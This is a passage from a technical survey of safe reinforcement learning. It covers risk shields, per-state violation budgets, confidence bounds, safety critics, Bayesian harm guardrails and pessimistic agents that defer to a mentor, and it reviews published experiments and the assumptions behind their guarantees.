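Both learned modes depend on H*. Goodall and Belardinelli justify the assumption with the example of a car that has passed its minimum stopping distance and must crash within a bounded time. The assumption can fail, as in the crossroads world of Brorholt and colleagues, where even a horizon of 75 steps was too short to reveal the dangerous road.

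### RECREG in experiments

Goodall and Belardinelli tested RECREG on small simulated tasks, with ten training runs for each setting, and measured performance over the last 100 episodes of training. The table gives the average reward and the share of episodes in which the agent broke the safety rule. The unrestricted agent uses plain Q-learning.

| Task | Permitted failures | Unrestricted | Exact | Model-based | Model-free |
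|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 4% | −0.02; 100% | −21.4; 4.9% | −22.9; 1.5% | −21.7; 3.9% |
| Slippery bridge | 5% | 0.30; 63.2% | 1.00; 0% | 1.00; 0.2% | 1.00; 0.2% |
| Bomb grid | 1% | 32.7; 100% | 26.3; 0.3% | 23.2; 0.4% | 26.5; 2.1% |
| Pacman | 1% | 0.99; 60.4% | 1.00; 0.3% | 0.06; 1.6% | 0.91; 10.6% |

In media streaming, the agent pays one unit whenever it uses the faster of two settings to keep a buffer from running empty. The unrestricted agent almost never paid, and its buffer always ran empty. In the bomb grid, an agent that touches a bomb must reach a certain kind of square and stay there briefly, all within ten steps. (The tables give the limit for this grid as 1 per cent, but the appendix gives 2.5 per cent, which the model-free mode would have met.)

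The exact mode isolates the limit's effect on reward. The limit did not reduce reward in Pacman or on the bridge, because the agent could reach its goal safely. In the bomb grid, where safety and reward conflict, it reduced reward by about a fifth.

In Pacman, the agents had trouble because they had to learn the probabilities. The model-based agent failed in 1.6 per cent of episodes but hardly ever got the food, while the model-free agent usually got it but failed ten times as often as permitted. Q-learning with a penalty for failure did about as well as the model-free agent, with a reward of 0.93 and a failure rate of 11.7 per cent. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute such deviations to the difficulty of estimation and exploration in larger state spaces.

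Another version used neural networks for tasks where the agent sees only images, with a limit of 0.01 at every step. In the submarine game Seaquest, an episode can last 27,000 steps, so the step limits could add up to 270, which gives no useful bound on the probability of failure over the episode. In three simulated driving tasks, the restriction still reduced the violation rate by 89 to 96 per cent, but the reward also fell, by 22 per cent in the easiest task and by about 60 per cent in the other two.

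### A budget for each next state

The method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoids the problem with states B and C by giving each possible next state its own allowance, which they call a violation budget. The budget y starts at the failure probability allowed for the run. When the agent chooses an action, it also chooses a budget v(s′) for every next state, subject to

Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) ≤ y

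An unsafe state always has a budget of 1. Any other state's budget must be at least the lowest risk the agent can guarantee from there. If the transition probabilities are known only to lie within intervals, the inequality must hold for the worst probabilities in those intervals.

An agent with a risk budget of 0.05 has a 0.5 probability of ending up in B and the same probability of ending up in C. It must give B a budget of at least 0.08, which uses 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04 of the total. The remaining 0.01 allows C a budget of 0.02, since 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. To keep the total at 0.05, an agent that reaches C may therefore take a risk of 0.02 but not 0.05.

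The agent may also choose at random between actions. Suppose a two-step run on the walkway has a budget of 0.10, and the observed frequencies are the true probabilities. The outer step leads to the edge with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot in the middle, where it cannot fall in the one remaining step. The robot can therefore give the middle a budget of zero and the edge a budget of 0.10/0.9, or about 0.111. At the edge, retreating has a risk of 0.05 and advancing has a risk of 0.20. The robot may advance with a probability of up to about 0.41, since 0.59 × 0.05 + 0.41 × 0.20 is about 0.111. A limit of 0.10 on each action would forbid advancing.

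The guarantee holds because the budget cannot increase on average from one step to the next. It starts at 0.10 and equals 1 whenever the robot has fallen, so the probability of a fall is at most 0.10. The agent also always has a permitted action, because every state it might reach has a budget large enough for the safest behaviour there.

Dividing the budget makes the agent's task harder, since it has to learn good budgets as well as good actions. Goodall and Belardinelli compared the exact mode of RECREG with ProbShield, an earlier version of this method for known probabilities. RECREG earned more reward in all four tasks, including 26.3 to ProbShield's 19.0 in the bomb grid. They attribute the difference to the size of ProbShield's action space, but the two methods also used different learning algorithms. The settings also list a single initial bound of 0.01 for ProbShield. If that bound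 applied to media streaming, ProbShield had to meet a much stricter limit there than RECREG's 0.04.

### Which guarantees can hold together

Heck and colleagues study what a shield can guarantee about a whole run when the transition probabilities are known. They define two strong guarantees. A shield is safe if no agent that uses it exceeds the permitted failure probability, and permissive if it never interferes with an agent that would have stayed within that limit without it. Classical shields, which permit no risk, have both properties. Heck and colleagues use an example of two rooms to show that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield has both.

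The shields they study give up different parts of this:

| Shield | Safe over the run? | Never blocks an acceptable agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Relative limit on each action | no | no |
| Optimistic: assumes the safest behaviour wherever the run did not go | no | yes |
| Pessimistic: assumes the worst behaviour wherever the run did not go | yes | no |
| Saturated: cannot permit more without becoming unsafe | yes | no |

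The optimistic shield keeps a total of the extra risk the agent has taken, with each choice weighted by the probability of reaching it. Suppose the limit for the three hazards is 0.2 and the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to take the first. The lowest possible risk is 0.1, so the agent can add up to 0.1. The coin toss adds 0.045, so the shield permits it. The pessimistic shield starts from the highest possible risk, 0.271, and blocks all but the safest actions until the agent has reduced it to 0.2. The coin toss reduces the risk by only 0.0405, so this shield blocks it.

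The agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability, and its total probability of failure must not exceed 0.5. The optimistic shield permits the fatal action in either room because each choice adds only 0.5 to the total. An agent that would take the fatal action in whichever room it enters is therefore certain to fail. A saturated shield might permit the fatal action in the first room and block it in the second.

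The budget method avoids the impossibility result by requiring more information from the agent. An agent that plans to take the fatal action only in the first room gives that room a budget of 1 and the second a budget of 0, which reveals its plans for the room it does not enter. Heck and colleagues' shields receive only the path the agent took and the choices it made along the way.

A safe shield can be built from records of an agent's behaviour. It starts by permitting only the safest actions. Each recorded choice is then considered in turn and added if even the riskiest agent the shield would permit stays within the limit. The order matters because adding a risky but useless action early can prevent a useful one from being added later. More actions can be added once the shield is in use, but only between runs. If they were added during a run, the shield could permit the fatal action in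 whichever room the agent had just entered. The agent would then be certain to fail, even though the shield in use at any moment was safe.

Their experiments covered four simulated tasks, each with three agents and three limits. They computed or simulated the failure probability and the share of an agent's choices that the shield left unchanged over 50 steps. The table shows some results for agents trained only for reward. The "fixed margin" shield is memoryless and compares each action's risk with the lowest risk available.

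| Task | Limit for the run | Failures, no shield | Fixed margin: failures; choices allowed | Built from records: failures; choices allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 10% | 12.5% | 0%; 2.0% | 10.0%; 20.2% |
| Power management | 5% | 47.9% | 47.9%; 100% | 5.0%; 84.8% |
| Drone, small map | 20% | 24.0% | 24.0%; 100% | 20.0%; 65.6% |
| Drone, large map | 20% | 91.2% | 13.9%; 91.5% | 20.0%; 74.3% |

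In power management, the agent serves requests until its battery runs out. The memoryless shield blocked almost nothing there, and the agent failed nearly ten times as often as the limit for the run allowed. On the large drone map, a memoryless shield met the limit and permitted more actions than the safe shield did, but it was not guaranteed to meet the limit. In most cases, the shields built from records permitted the most actions of any that met the limit.

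Memory was often essential. In the corridor, a safe shield that ignored the history permitted only 2 per cent of the agent's choices, no more than a classical shield did. The experiments do not measure reward, and blocking a few important choices may reduce it more than blocking many trivial ones.

### Errors in the bounds also add up

All these methods can fail in a second way if the agent has estimated the probabilities from data, because some of its upper bounds may be too low. If a route depends on 50 bounds, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of being too low, the chance that none of them is too low is about 8 per cent.

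The total error probability depends on the number of different bounds, not on how often the agent consults them. A bound computed once from fixed data is either right at every use or wrong at every use. The theorem for RECREG's model-based mode nevertheless adds an error probability of 2δ at every step. For 95 per cent confidence over 400 steps, δ would have to be about 0.00006, and over an endless run the total exceeds 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Part of this added error is unnecessary, because a single error probability covers every use of an estimated model that stays fixed. Only a check that draws new random simulations each time adds a new chance of error.

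Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use one joint confidence level for all transitions, so their guarantee covers any number of actions and runs, as long as the data stay fixed.

The overall chance of failure in a run depends on both the failure limit and the confidence level. Suppose a method limits failures to 1 per cent of runs, with 95 per cent confidence in the bounds. The limit is not guaranteed in the other 5 per cent of cases, so the overall chance of failure could be as high as 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6 per cent. A wrong bound also affects every robot that uses the same data, so their failures would tend to occur together.

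### What a sound guarantee must contain

A sound guarantee must state the period it covers and the total probability of failure allowed in that period. The total must include any risk the agent cannot avoid at the start and the risk of its fallback behavior when no other action is permitted. The agent must also either track the risk it has already used or follow per-step limits, fixed in advance, that add up to the total. If the agent learns the probabilities, a single joint confidence level must cover all the bounds it relies on, every time it uses them.

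Risk accumulates over runs as it does over steps, so a designer who cannot replace the robot should limit the total risk over its whole working life, including training. If that life consists of 100 runs of 100 steps and the total limit is 5 per cent, dividing it equally gives each step a limit of 0.000005. The agent would need to try a single risky action about 600,000 times without a failure before a 95 per cent Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the action's probability of failure fell to that limit.

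## Estimating risk in states the agent has rarely visited

Visit counts are useful only if the agent returns to the same states, which a real robot almost never does. For example, if a robot arm's state consists of 19 numbers, such as positions, speeds and forces, dividing the range of each number into ten parts gives 10¹⁹ states. An arm that acts ten times a second passes through only about 100,000 of them in three hours. Nearly every state it reaches is new, so the upper bounds on the probability of failure stay close to 1.

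The agent therefore has to use evidence from other states, which could also let it permit an action it has never tried. Using this evidence requires an assumption about how the states are related. For example, if a robot has taken one step at each of 299 spots without falling, it can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the average risk of falling at those spots is below 0.01. But it can conclude nothing about a 300th spot unless it assumes that the spot resembles the others.

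A hard case for any such assumption is two spots on the walkway, A and B, that look the same to the robot. The robot has often taken an outer step from A, which leads to more paving, but has never taken one from B, which leads over the edge.

### Counting visits to nearby states

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* replaces the visit count with a weighted count that includes nearby states. Its algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, works on a grid where each state has an unknown safety score, such as how level the ground is, and is safe if that score is at least h. The agent receives a noisy measurement of the score in each state it visits, and the algorithm bounds this score instead of a failure probability. The algorithm does not cover slippery floors because it assumes the agent knows exactly where each action leads.

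For each state s, the agent gives every past measurement a weight that depends on its distance from s, then adds up the weights to get a total, κ. The weight is zero beyond a distance λ, called the bandwidth. In the simplest version, every measurement within λ of s has a weight of 1, so κ is the number of these measurements and the estimated score of s is their average. A new measurement changes the totals only for states within λ of it, so the work per step does not grow with the length of the run.

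Averaging over neighbours introduces an error, because their scores differ from the score of s. To limit this error, the paper assumes that the score is Lipschitz continuous with a known constant L, meaning that it changes by at most L per unit of distance. With equal weights, the true score then differs from the estimate by less than

β = Lλ + σ · (√(1 + κ) / κ) · √(2 ln(2|S| · √(1 + κ) / δ))

where σ measures the noise and |S| is the number of states. This holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all states and all times together, so the agent can check the bound as often as it likes.

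The first term, Lλ, does not shrink with more data. With the paper's settings for a grid of 400 states (L = 0.08, λ = 1, σ = 0.04 and δ = 0.05), β is 0.33 after one measurement, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after 100, and it always stays above 0.08. A smaller bandwidth lowers this minimum but leaves fewer measurements to average. If the score were a failure probability, the agent could certify a risk below 0.01 only if Lλ were below 0.01.

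The agent applies the threshold to the lower end of the interval. It certifies a state s if some state s′ that it has already certified satisfies

estimate(s′) − β(s′) − L · distance(s, s′) ≥ h

The agent can certify a state it has never visited, but that state must also be reachable from the certified states and offer a way back to them. The agent starts from a few states known to be safe and takes measurements at the border of the certified set, where it is least certain. Under its assumptions, the paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state.

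In the main experiment, a simulated rover explored a 40 by 40 grid taken from Martian terrain data. Slopes above 29 degrees were unsafe, which ruled out a sixth of the grid. CoLSAFE-MDP had no violations and finished exploring in 0.79 seconds. SNO-MDP, an earlier algorithm that uses the Gaussian processes described below, had one violation and took 10.73 seconds. The paper also reports 1,979 certified states for CoLSAFE-MDP and 674 for SNO-MDP, but the grid has only 1,600 states, so the first figure cannot be right as described. The two counts are also hard to compare because SNO-MDP used a rule for stopping its expansion early.

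The value of L is a more serious concern. The paper kept it at 0.08 for Mars, where the score is minus the tangent of the slope and the tangent of the 29-degree limit is 0.55. If neighbouring cells are one unit apart, this assumes that level ground takes at least seven cells to steepen to the limit. The terrain surrounds an impact crater, and the paper does not report checking whether any slope changes faster. If one does, the theorem doesn't apply, and the absence of violations is only an empirical result from one map.

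The step from B breaks the assumption. Suppose h is 0 and the agent has measured a score of 0.5 at B, with β at 0.1. For the cell beyond the edge, the agent calculates 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.08 = 0.32, so it certifies the cell and steps off. Raising L to cover the drop would probably keep the agent from ever leaving its starting area. If the score falls by 5 at the edge, L must be at least 5, and the agent could then certify a new cell only from a neighbour whose score was more than 5 above the limit.

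A better remedy is to measure something that changes gradually. When a robot moves one metre, its distance from the nearest edge changes by at most one metre, so L = 1 is correct for any walkway. A robot with a depth sensor could use that distance as its score, which would differ between A and B even though their paving looks the same.

### Gaussian processes

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* brought this method of expanding a certified set to Markov decision processes with an algorithm called SafeMDP. SafeMDP models the safety score with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. A formula called the kernel specifies how strongly the scores of any two states are correlated, usually based on the distance between them. Measuring one state therefore changes the estimates for all states correlated with it.

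The variance of the estimate takes the place of the visit count. Suppose the agent has measured one neighbouring state n times, with noise variance σ². If the score has a prior variance of 1 and the two states have a correlation of ρ, the variance at the unvisited state is

1 − ρ² · n / (n + σ²)

The variance falls as the number of measurements n grows, but never below 1 − ρ². With a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation stays above 0.43 however often the agent measures the neighbour. The variance depends on where the agent took its measurements but not on their values, so a surprising drop in one place does not make the agent more cautious elsewhere unless someone refits the kernel.

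SafeMDP uses the estimate minus √β_t standard deviations as its lower bound on the score after t measurements. The paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent stays safe and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, to within a chosen accuracy. The proof requires

β_t = 2B + 300 γ_t · ln³(t/δ)

where B limits how rough the score can be and γ_t is the most information that t measurements can provide. This makes the margin enormous. For 525 measurements and δ at 0.05, it is about 490 standard deviations even if γ_t is only 1.

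The paper's Mars experiment used a margin of √2, or about 1.4, standard deviations. If the model is right, the true score of a single state then has about an 8 per cent chance of falling below its bound. In an area of 120 by 70 metres, the simulated rover explored more than 80 per cent of the ground it could safely reach, without making an unsafe move. The result is encouraging, but the theorem explains little of it, and the kernel needed tuning for the rover to explore while staying safe.

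Under the tuned kernel, heights stay correlated over about 14.5 metres, so before any measurements, the height difference between adjacent one-metre cells has a standard deviation of about 0.9 metres. A ten-metre cliff would be 11 standard deviations from the mean, so a robot using this model would treat the step from B much like the step from A. The paper acknowledges that without prior knowledge, safety cannot be guaranteed if the score can jump.

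### Pessimism in a learned world model

CoLSAFE-MDP and SafeMDP need to know where each action leads. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, instead have the agent learn a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, along with a margin of error. Every model that stays within the margin counts as plausible. The agent may use a policy π only if

max J_c(π, f) ≤ d

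where J_c(π, f) is the expected cost of an episode under model f, the maximum runs over all plausible models, and d is the limit. This extends the worst-case calculation for interval MDPs to continuous states. The model's margin of error replaces the visit count, and the worst-case cost replaces the upper bound on failure.

The agent first follows permitted policies that lead to states where the model is least certain, then switches to seeking reward. For Gaussian-process models, As and colleagues prove that the probability that every episode satisfies the limit is at least 1 − δ. The proof assumes that the agent starts with a safe policy and that the dynamics are smooth, with known constants. It also requires the number of exploration episodes to grow with at least the sixth power of the episode length.

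ActSafe learned to swing up a simulated pendulum within ten episodes. It had no safety violations while exploring, whereas a version that relied on the average model without a margin of error was unsafe. Including the margin lowered the final reward.

For tasks with camera images, ActSafe replaces the Gaussian process with an ensemble, a group of neural networks that learn the same task separately. These networks are then the only plausible models considered, so the "worst case" is only the worst of their predictions, and the proof no longer applies. Untrained networks also can't reliably predict danger, so the agent begins with 200,000 warm-up steps, less than 5 per cent of the total, during which violations carry no penalty. After that, it violated the limit much less than the algorithms it was compared with.

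In *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024), As, Krause and Sukhija tested an earlier version of this approach. Their agent stayed within its limit throughout training, while two other algorithms took about 1.5 million steps to meet it. But the limit was an average cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode, which can allow some unsafe steps in every episode. They concede that proving exploration will be safe is practically impossible in general, because nobody can realistically satisfy the assumptions.

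SOOPER, the algorithm that Wendl and colleagues tested on a race car, adds a penalty for uncertainty to the predicted cost of every step instead of searching for the worst model. The penalty is λ times the model's margin of error. Wendl and colleagues prove that the total is an upper bound on the true cost if λ is large enough. Their formula for λ contains the factor γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 at a discount factor of 0.99. With four state variables, a maximum cost of 1, noise of 0.1 and a confidence multiplier of 2, λ is about 5,900. A margin of error of only 0.001 would then add almost 6 to the cost of each step, and the agent would rarely leave its safe policy.

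The upper bound is proved only for an idealised model. The tested version used an ensemble of neural networks, which has not been shown to satisfy the proof's assumptions. It stayed within its limits in all five simulated tasks where the dynamics differed from those used to train the starting policy, and in a balancing task with camera images. These results support the method in practice.

The two spots on the walkway may produce the same camera image, and a model without memory must then make the same prediction for both. ActSafe's model keeps a summary of earlier images, so it might distinguish B from A if the robot saw the edge on its way there. But if no edge appears in the training data, every network in the ensemble has learned from the same safe steps at A. The networks may then all predict that the step from B is safe, and their agreement would wrongly indicate low uncertainty.

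### Neural networks that predict failure

A safety critic is a neural network that predicts the failure probability of an action directly, without a world model. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained one to satisfy

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · average of Q(s′, a′)

where I(s) is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. Their algorithm, SQRL, permits only actions for which Q is at most a threshold ε. This is the familiar permitted-action rule, but with a discounted point estimate instead of an upper bound and with nothing in place of the visit count.

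The continuation policy is the agent's own policy, restricted by the critic. Srinivasan and colleagues train the two together, because data from earlier, less cautious policies would make the critic overestimate the danger of cautious actions. The critic has to learn from failures, so training begins where failures are tolerable, for example in a simulator or with a slow robot that a person watches. In simulated navigation, walking and object handling, the agents then had substantially fewer accidents on new tasks than standard methods.

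Recovery RL (2021) uses a similar critic to decide when a separate recovery policy should take over. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) tries to make the prediction behave like an upper bound by training the critic to overestimate risk. Training raises the prediction for actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the recorded data, so an untried action tends to get a higher predicted risk. But the training uses only states from the recorded data, so it does not directly control the prediction in a state the agent has never visited.

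Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, object that exaggerating risk everywhere blurs the difference between safe and dangerous actions, which makes it harder for the agent to improve. Their Uncertain Safety Critic exaggerates most where the critic is uncertain. It measures uncertainty by

u = gᵀ (Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ + cI)⁻¹ g

where g lists how much the prediction for an action would change with each parameter of the network, the sum runs over a batch of recorded data, I is the identity matrix and c is a small constant. This works as a generalised visit count. If the critic were a table with a separate entry for each action in each state, u would equal 1/(N + c), where N is the number of times the action appears in the batch. The strength of the exaggeration is ln(1 + u), doubled if the predicted cost is above average.

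The table shows the average reward and cost per episode for three tasks where a simulated car must reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. The cost limit appears to be 5 in each task.

| Task | No safety critic | Standard critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal2 | 8.74; 5.36 | 7.54; 5.65 | 8.65; 5.28 | 8.84; 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 6.20; 9.50 | 5.12; 5.96 | 5.48; 5.57 | 6.38; 6.01 |
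| CarButton2 | 7.51; 10.30 | 2.48; 4.04 | 6.45; 6.49 | 7.69; 6.32 |

Bethell and colleagues report that their method reduces violations by about 40 per cent. In CarButton1, this reduction is relative to an agent with no safety critic. Both older critics had slightly lower costs than the new method there, so its advantage over them is higher reward. Its average cost stayed above 5 in all three tasks. The critic influences policy training but does not block individual actions, and Bethell and colleagues give no safety guarantee.

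Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, use uncertainty to block actions. For each action, their critic predicts a risk and a variance, which is higher when less evidence supports the prediction. The variance depends partly on a number that acts like a count of imaginary observations, but the network predicts this number without counting anything. If either the risk or the variance reaches its threshold, a recovery policy trained on human demonstrations takes over.

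They tested this on a real robot arm that had to plug in a USB connector without pressing too hard or touching protected parts of a circuit board. Each method had three training sessions of three hours.

| Method | Unsafe events per session | Success rate of final policy |
|---|---|---|
| No safety filter (SERL) | 56 | 71% |
| Critic like SQRL's, with recovery policy | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI, threshold on risk only | 32 | 66% |
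| SEVI, thresholds on risk and variance | 15 | 83% |

Most of the improvement came from the threshold on variance. It made the robot safer and more successful, which is strong evidence that a predicted risk should not be trusted without some measure of the data behind it. Still, there were 15 unsafe events in three hours, or one every 12 minutes, and Shithil and Liu say that SEVI cannot guarantee zero violations. They chose its thresholds from 50 successful and 50 failed runs. The risk threshold was 0.65, but as with the 0.82 in Cautious RL, this does not mean that the designers accepted such a high chance of failure.

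The predicted variance behaves somewhat like a visit count. It fell steadily as Shithil and Liu trained the critic on 20, 100 and then 200 runs from one area where failures occurred. But the critic is less reliable in unfamiliar conditions. It flagged 82 per cent of unsafe runs in the usual setting, but only 57 per cent after Shithil and Liu added distracting objects and rearranged the cables.

Ju and colleagues treat uncertainty in almost the opposite way. Their safety filter for a four-legged robot bases its prediction on the most pessimistic networks in an ensemble, but corrects the robot's action less when the networks disagree. With the other terms in their formula set to 1, a disagreement of 1 halves the correction and a disagreement of 3 reduces it to a tenth. This prevents large corrections based on an unreliable prediction. It also weakens the filter in unfamiliar states, where SEVI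 would hand control to the recovery policy.

Neither approach solves the problem of the two similar spots. If A and B look almost the same, the critic will usually predict almost the same risk for both. The variance of its predictions will also be low for B, because it was trained on many similar images, so SEVI would let the robot take the step. The Uncertain Safety Critic could even reinforce the mistake. For the actions with the most uncertain predictions, it creates artificial training targets from the costs of similar actions whose uncertainty is low, so the step from B could be assigned the low cost of the step from A. To tell the two apart, the critic needs an input that differs between them, such as a depth reading, and examples of falls from places like B. If the robot must not fall, those examples have to come from a simulator or from others' accidents.

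## Bounding harm when several models fit the data

Using visit counts requires no assumption about which states are alike, but it does require assuming that the agent observes the whole state, that the transition probabilities never change, and that every state is correctly labeled safe or unsafe.

Suppose the robot has retreated from the edge of the walkway 299 times without a fall, which gives a 95 per cent Clopper-Pearson bound of 0.01. All the retreats took place in summer, when the true risk was 0.0001. In autumn, wet leaves raise the risk to 0.05. The bound was valid for summer conditions, but the risk is now five times the bound. More summer data would make the problem worse. After 3,000 safe summer retreats, the robot would have to fall about 26 times in autumn before its bound rose above 0.01.

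Now suppose leaves cover the edge on one retreat in ten all year round, and the robot can't see them. The average risk is about 0.005, so a bound of 0.01 is correct on average, but the risk is 0.05 whenever leaves cover the edge. Labels can also be wrong. If the robot's fall sensor misses half of all falls, we can conclude only that the risk is below 0.02 from 299 retreats with no recorded fall.

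### Keeping several models

A more general approach replaces the table of counts with complete models of the environment, which can include hidden leaves, changing seasons or a faulty sensor. The agent keeps many candidate models and weights each by the evidence, using Bayes' rule:

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) · P(D | τ)

Here τ is a model, D is the data so far, P(τ) is the model's prior weight, and P(D | τ) is the probability that the model gives to the data. (The Dirichlet beliefs described earlier apply the same rule to transition probabilities.)

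On the walkway, a "steady" model might put the risk of retreating at 0.0001 all year, while a "seasonal" model gives the same figure for summer but 0.05 for autumn. Both models fit the summer data equally well, so their relative weights don't change over the summer, however often the robot retreats. If the weights start at 0.9 for the steady model and 0.1 for the seasonal one, they are the same on the first day of autumn. The weighted average of the two predictions is then about 0.005, so a limit of 0.01 would permit retreating if it applied to the average, but not if it applied to the worst prediction, 0.05.

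*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the models to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. The committee's highest estimate of harm is at least as high as the correct member's. But a large committee will usually include someone who expects disaster from every action, so the agent needs to drop implausible theories without dropping the correct one.

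The proposed guardrail checks each action before the agent takes it. Harm is a binary event H, and every model gives the probability of H in a context x, which consists of the state and the action being checked. The guardrail computes an upper bound on the probability of harm under the true model, τ*, and rejects the action if the bound exceeds a threshold C, which has the same role as the critical probability.

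### Bounds for independent and dependent data

The first bound assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. As data accumulate, the weight of the true model then approaches 1. The guardrail picks the cautious model τ̃ that maximises P(τ | D) · P(H | x, τ, D), its weight times the harm it predicts. After enough observations,

P(H | x, τ*, D) ≤ P(H | x, τ̃, D)

Once the true model has the largest weight, another model can have a larger product of weight and predicted harm only if it predicts more harm.

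The theorem does not give the number of observations needed, and summer data are not a random sample of the year. If the seasonal model had started with a weight of 0.001, its product in autumn would be 0.00005. The steady model's product would be about 0.0001, so the guardrail would use that model's prediction and permit the retreat.

The second bound allows the observations to depend on one another, as they do when an agent's actions affect what it sees next. The true model may then never dominate, but its weight is unlikely to collapse. With probability at least 1 − δ, it never falls below δ · P(τ*), a fraction δ of its prior weight. This gives a weak bound that holds at all times together:

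P(H | x, τ*, D) ≤ max [P(τ | D) · P(H | x, τ, D)] / (δ · P(τ*))

The maximum is strictly a supremum, because there may be infinitely many models. The bound can easily be useless. For example, if the seasonal model is true and has a prior weight of 0.1, and δ is 0.05, the bound for the first autumn retreat is 0.005/0.005, or 1.

A stronger version first discards implausible models. The guardrail ranks the models by weight and keeps a model only if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. If α < δ · P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times together,

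P(H | x, τ*, D) ≤ max P(H | x, τ, D), over the models it keeps

This holds because the true model's weight stays at or above δ · P(τ*), which is more than α, and the combined weight can't exceed 1. The true model therefore always passes the test. On the walkway, the guardrail would keep the seasonal model and reject the retreat. The guarantee covers all times together, so the agent can check it as often as needed, as with a confidence sequence.

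All three bounds assume that the true model has some prior weight. If nobody included a model in which autumn differs from summer, the highest estimate among the included models may be 0.0001. Even when the true model is included, the designer needs its prior weight to set α but does not know it. A smaller α is safer but keeps more models. With α at 0.0005 and a leading model with half the total weight, the guardrail could have to check almost 1,400 models.

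### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a bandit, a task in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown rewards. Each of the ten actions had ten binary features. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined which features added to the average reward, and each reward included random noise. The agent initially considered all 1,024 possible lists equally likely and updated its beliefs after every reward.

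The bandit exploded and ended the episode if a single reward exceeded a threshold, which was set at about the average reward of the best action. The actions with the highest average reward were therefore the most dangerous. Episodes lasted at most 25 steps, and ended early if the guardrail rejected every action. The table summarises the results over 10,000 episodes.

| Estimate compared with C | Deaths and reward |
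|---|---|
| Harm under the true model | almost no deaths at small C, many at C = 0.1 |
| Weighted average over all models | no deaths at small C; at larger C, frequent deaths and generally less reward than with the true model |
| Worst plausible model, α near 0 | almost every action rejected, so few deaths and little reward, even at larger C |
| Worst plausible model, α near 1 | few actions rejected and frequent deaths; more reward up to a point, but at C = 0.1 early deaths began to reduce it |
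| Cautious model from the independent-data bound | about as cautious as α near 0 |

Even the guardrail that used the true model allowed many deaths at C = 0.1, because an agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 0.1 risk of death, has a 93 per cent chance of dying.

In a second test, the agent chose actions at random, and Bengio and colleagues compared the guardrail's estimates with the true risks. At large α, the estimates were too high more often than the theorem guaranteed, but mostly for less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, they were usually too low. A guardrail can therefore satisfy the theorem's guarantee overall while underestimating the risk of the actions most likely to kill the agent.

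With 1,024 equally likely lists, the theorem gives 95 per cent confidence only if α is below about 0.00005, and it guarantees nothing if α is above about 0.001. At α = 1, the guardrail keeps only the most probable model, so it protects against error no better than a point estimate.

The conditions favoured the method because the true model was always on the list and the list was short enough to check in full. Even so, at moderate values of α the guardrail did about as well as the weighted average, sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward and sometimes the reverse. The experiment shows that a small α prevents deaths, but it does not show that assuming the worst gives a better trade-off than averaging.

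### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, build pessimism into the agent's choice of policy instead of adding a guardrail. Their agent ranks its models by weight and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover more than a fraction β of its belief. It then chooses the policy whose expected reward is highest in the worst of those models:

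π = argmax over policies of [min over the kept models ν of V(π, ν)]

V(π, ν) is the discounted reward that model ν predicts for policy π. When β is 0.95, the agent ignores at most the least probable 5 per cent of its belief. The method doesn't require anyone to specify which outcomes are harmful. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and real rewards always exceed some positive minimum, so the agent's models can predict a reward of zero even though it never receives one.

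Such an agent would rarely explore, so it can hand a decision to a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step, it draws one model of the world and one of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates how much reward that mentor would earn in that world. It defers if this reward exceeds its own pessimistic forecast by more than a random margin, or if that forecast is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor, while the probability of deferring approaches zero.

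Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened and that a computer could recognise from the agent's history within a set limit on computation. The probability that the agent never causes E before the mentor does is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w)

where w is the prior weight of the true model and c depends on E. The proof imagines a model that matches the true one until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. As long as E has not happened, no data can count against this model, just as no summer data could count against the seasonal one. Its weight therefore stays at c times that of the true model. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the imagined model, expects nothing from causing E, and either does something else or asks the mentor.

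The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a 95 per cent guarantee needs β to be at least 0.9999995. But a pessimistic agent can still improve on its mentor. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, although heads gives twice the reward. However high β is, the agent learns to choose heads more often than the mentor does.

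Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, simplify the design. Their agent averages over its models instead of searching for the worst one. It believes that rewards can fall as low as −L, although the real ones lie between 0 and 1. Once it is used to good rewards, it therefore sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. It hands control to a mentor whenever its forecast drops to −1 or below. It also does so at random, but less and less often.

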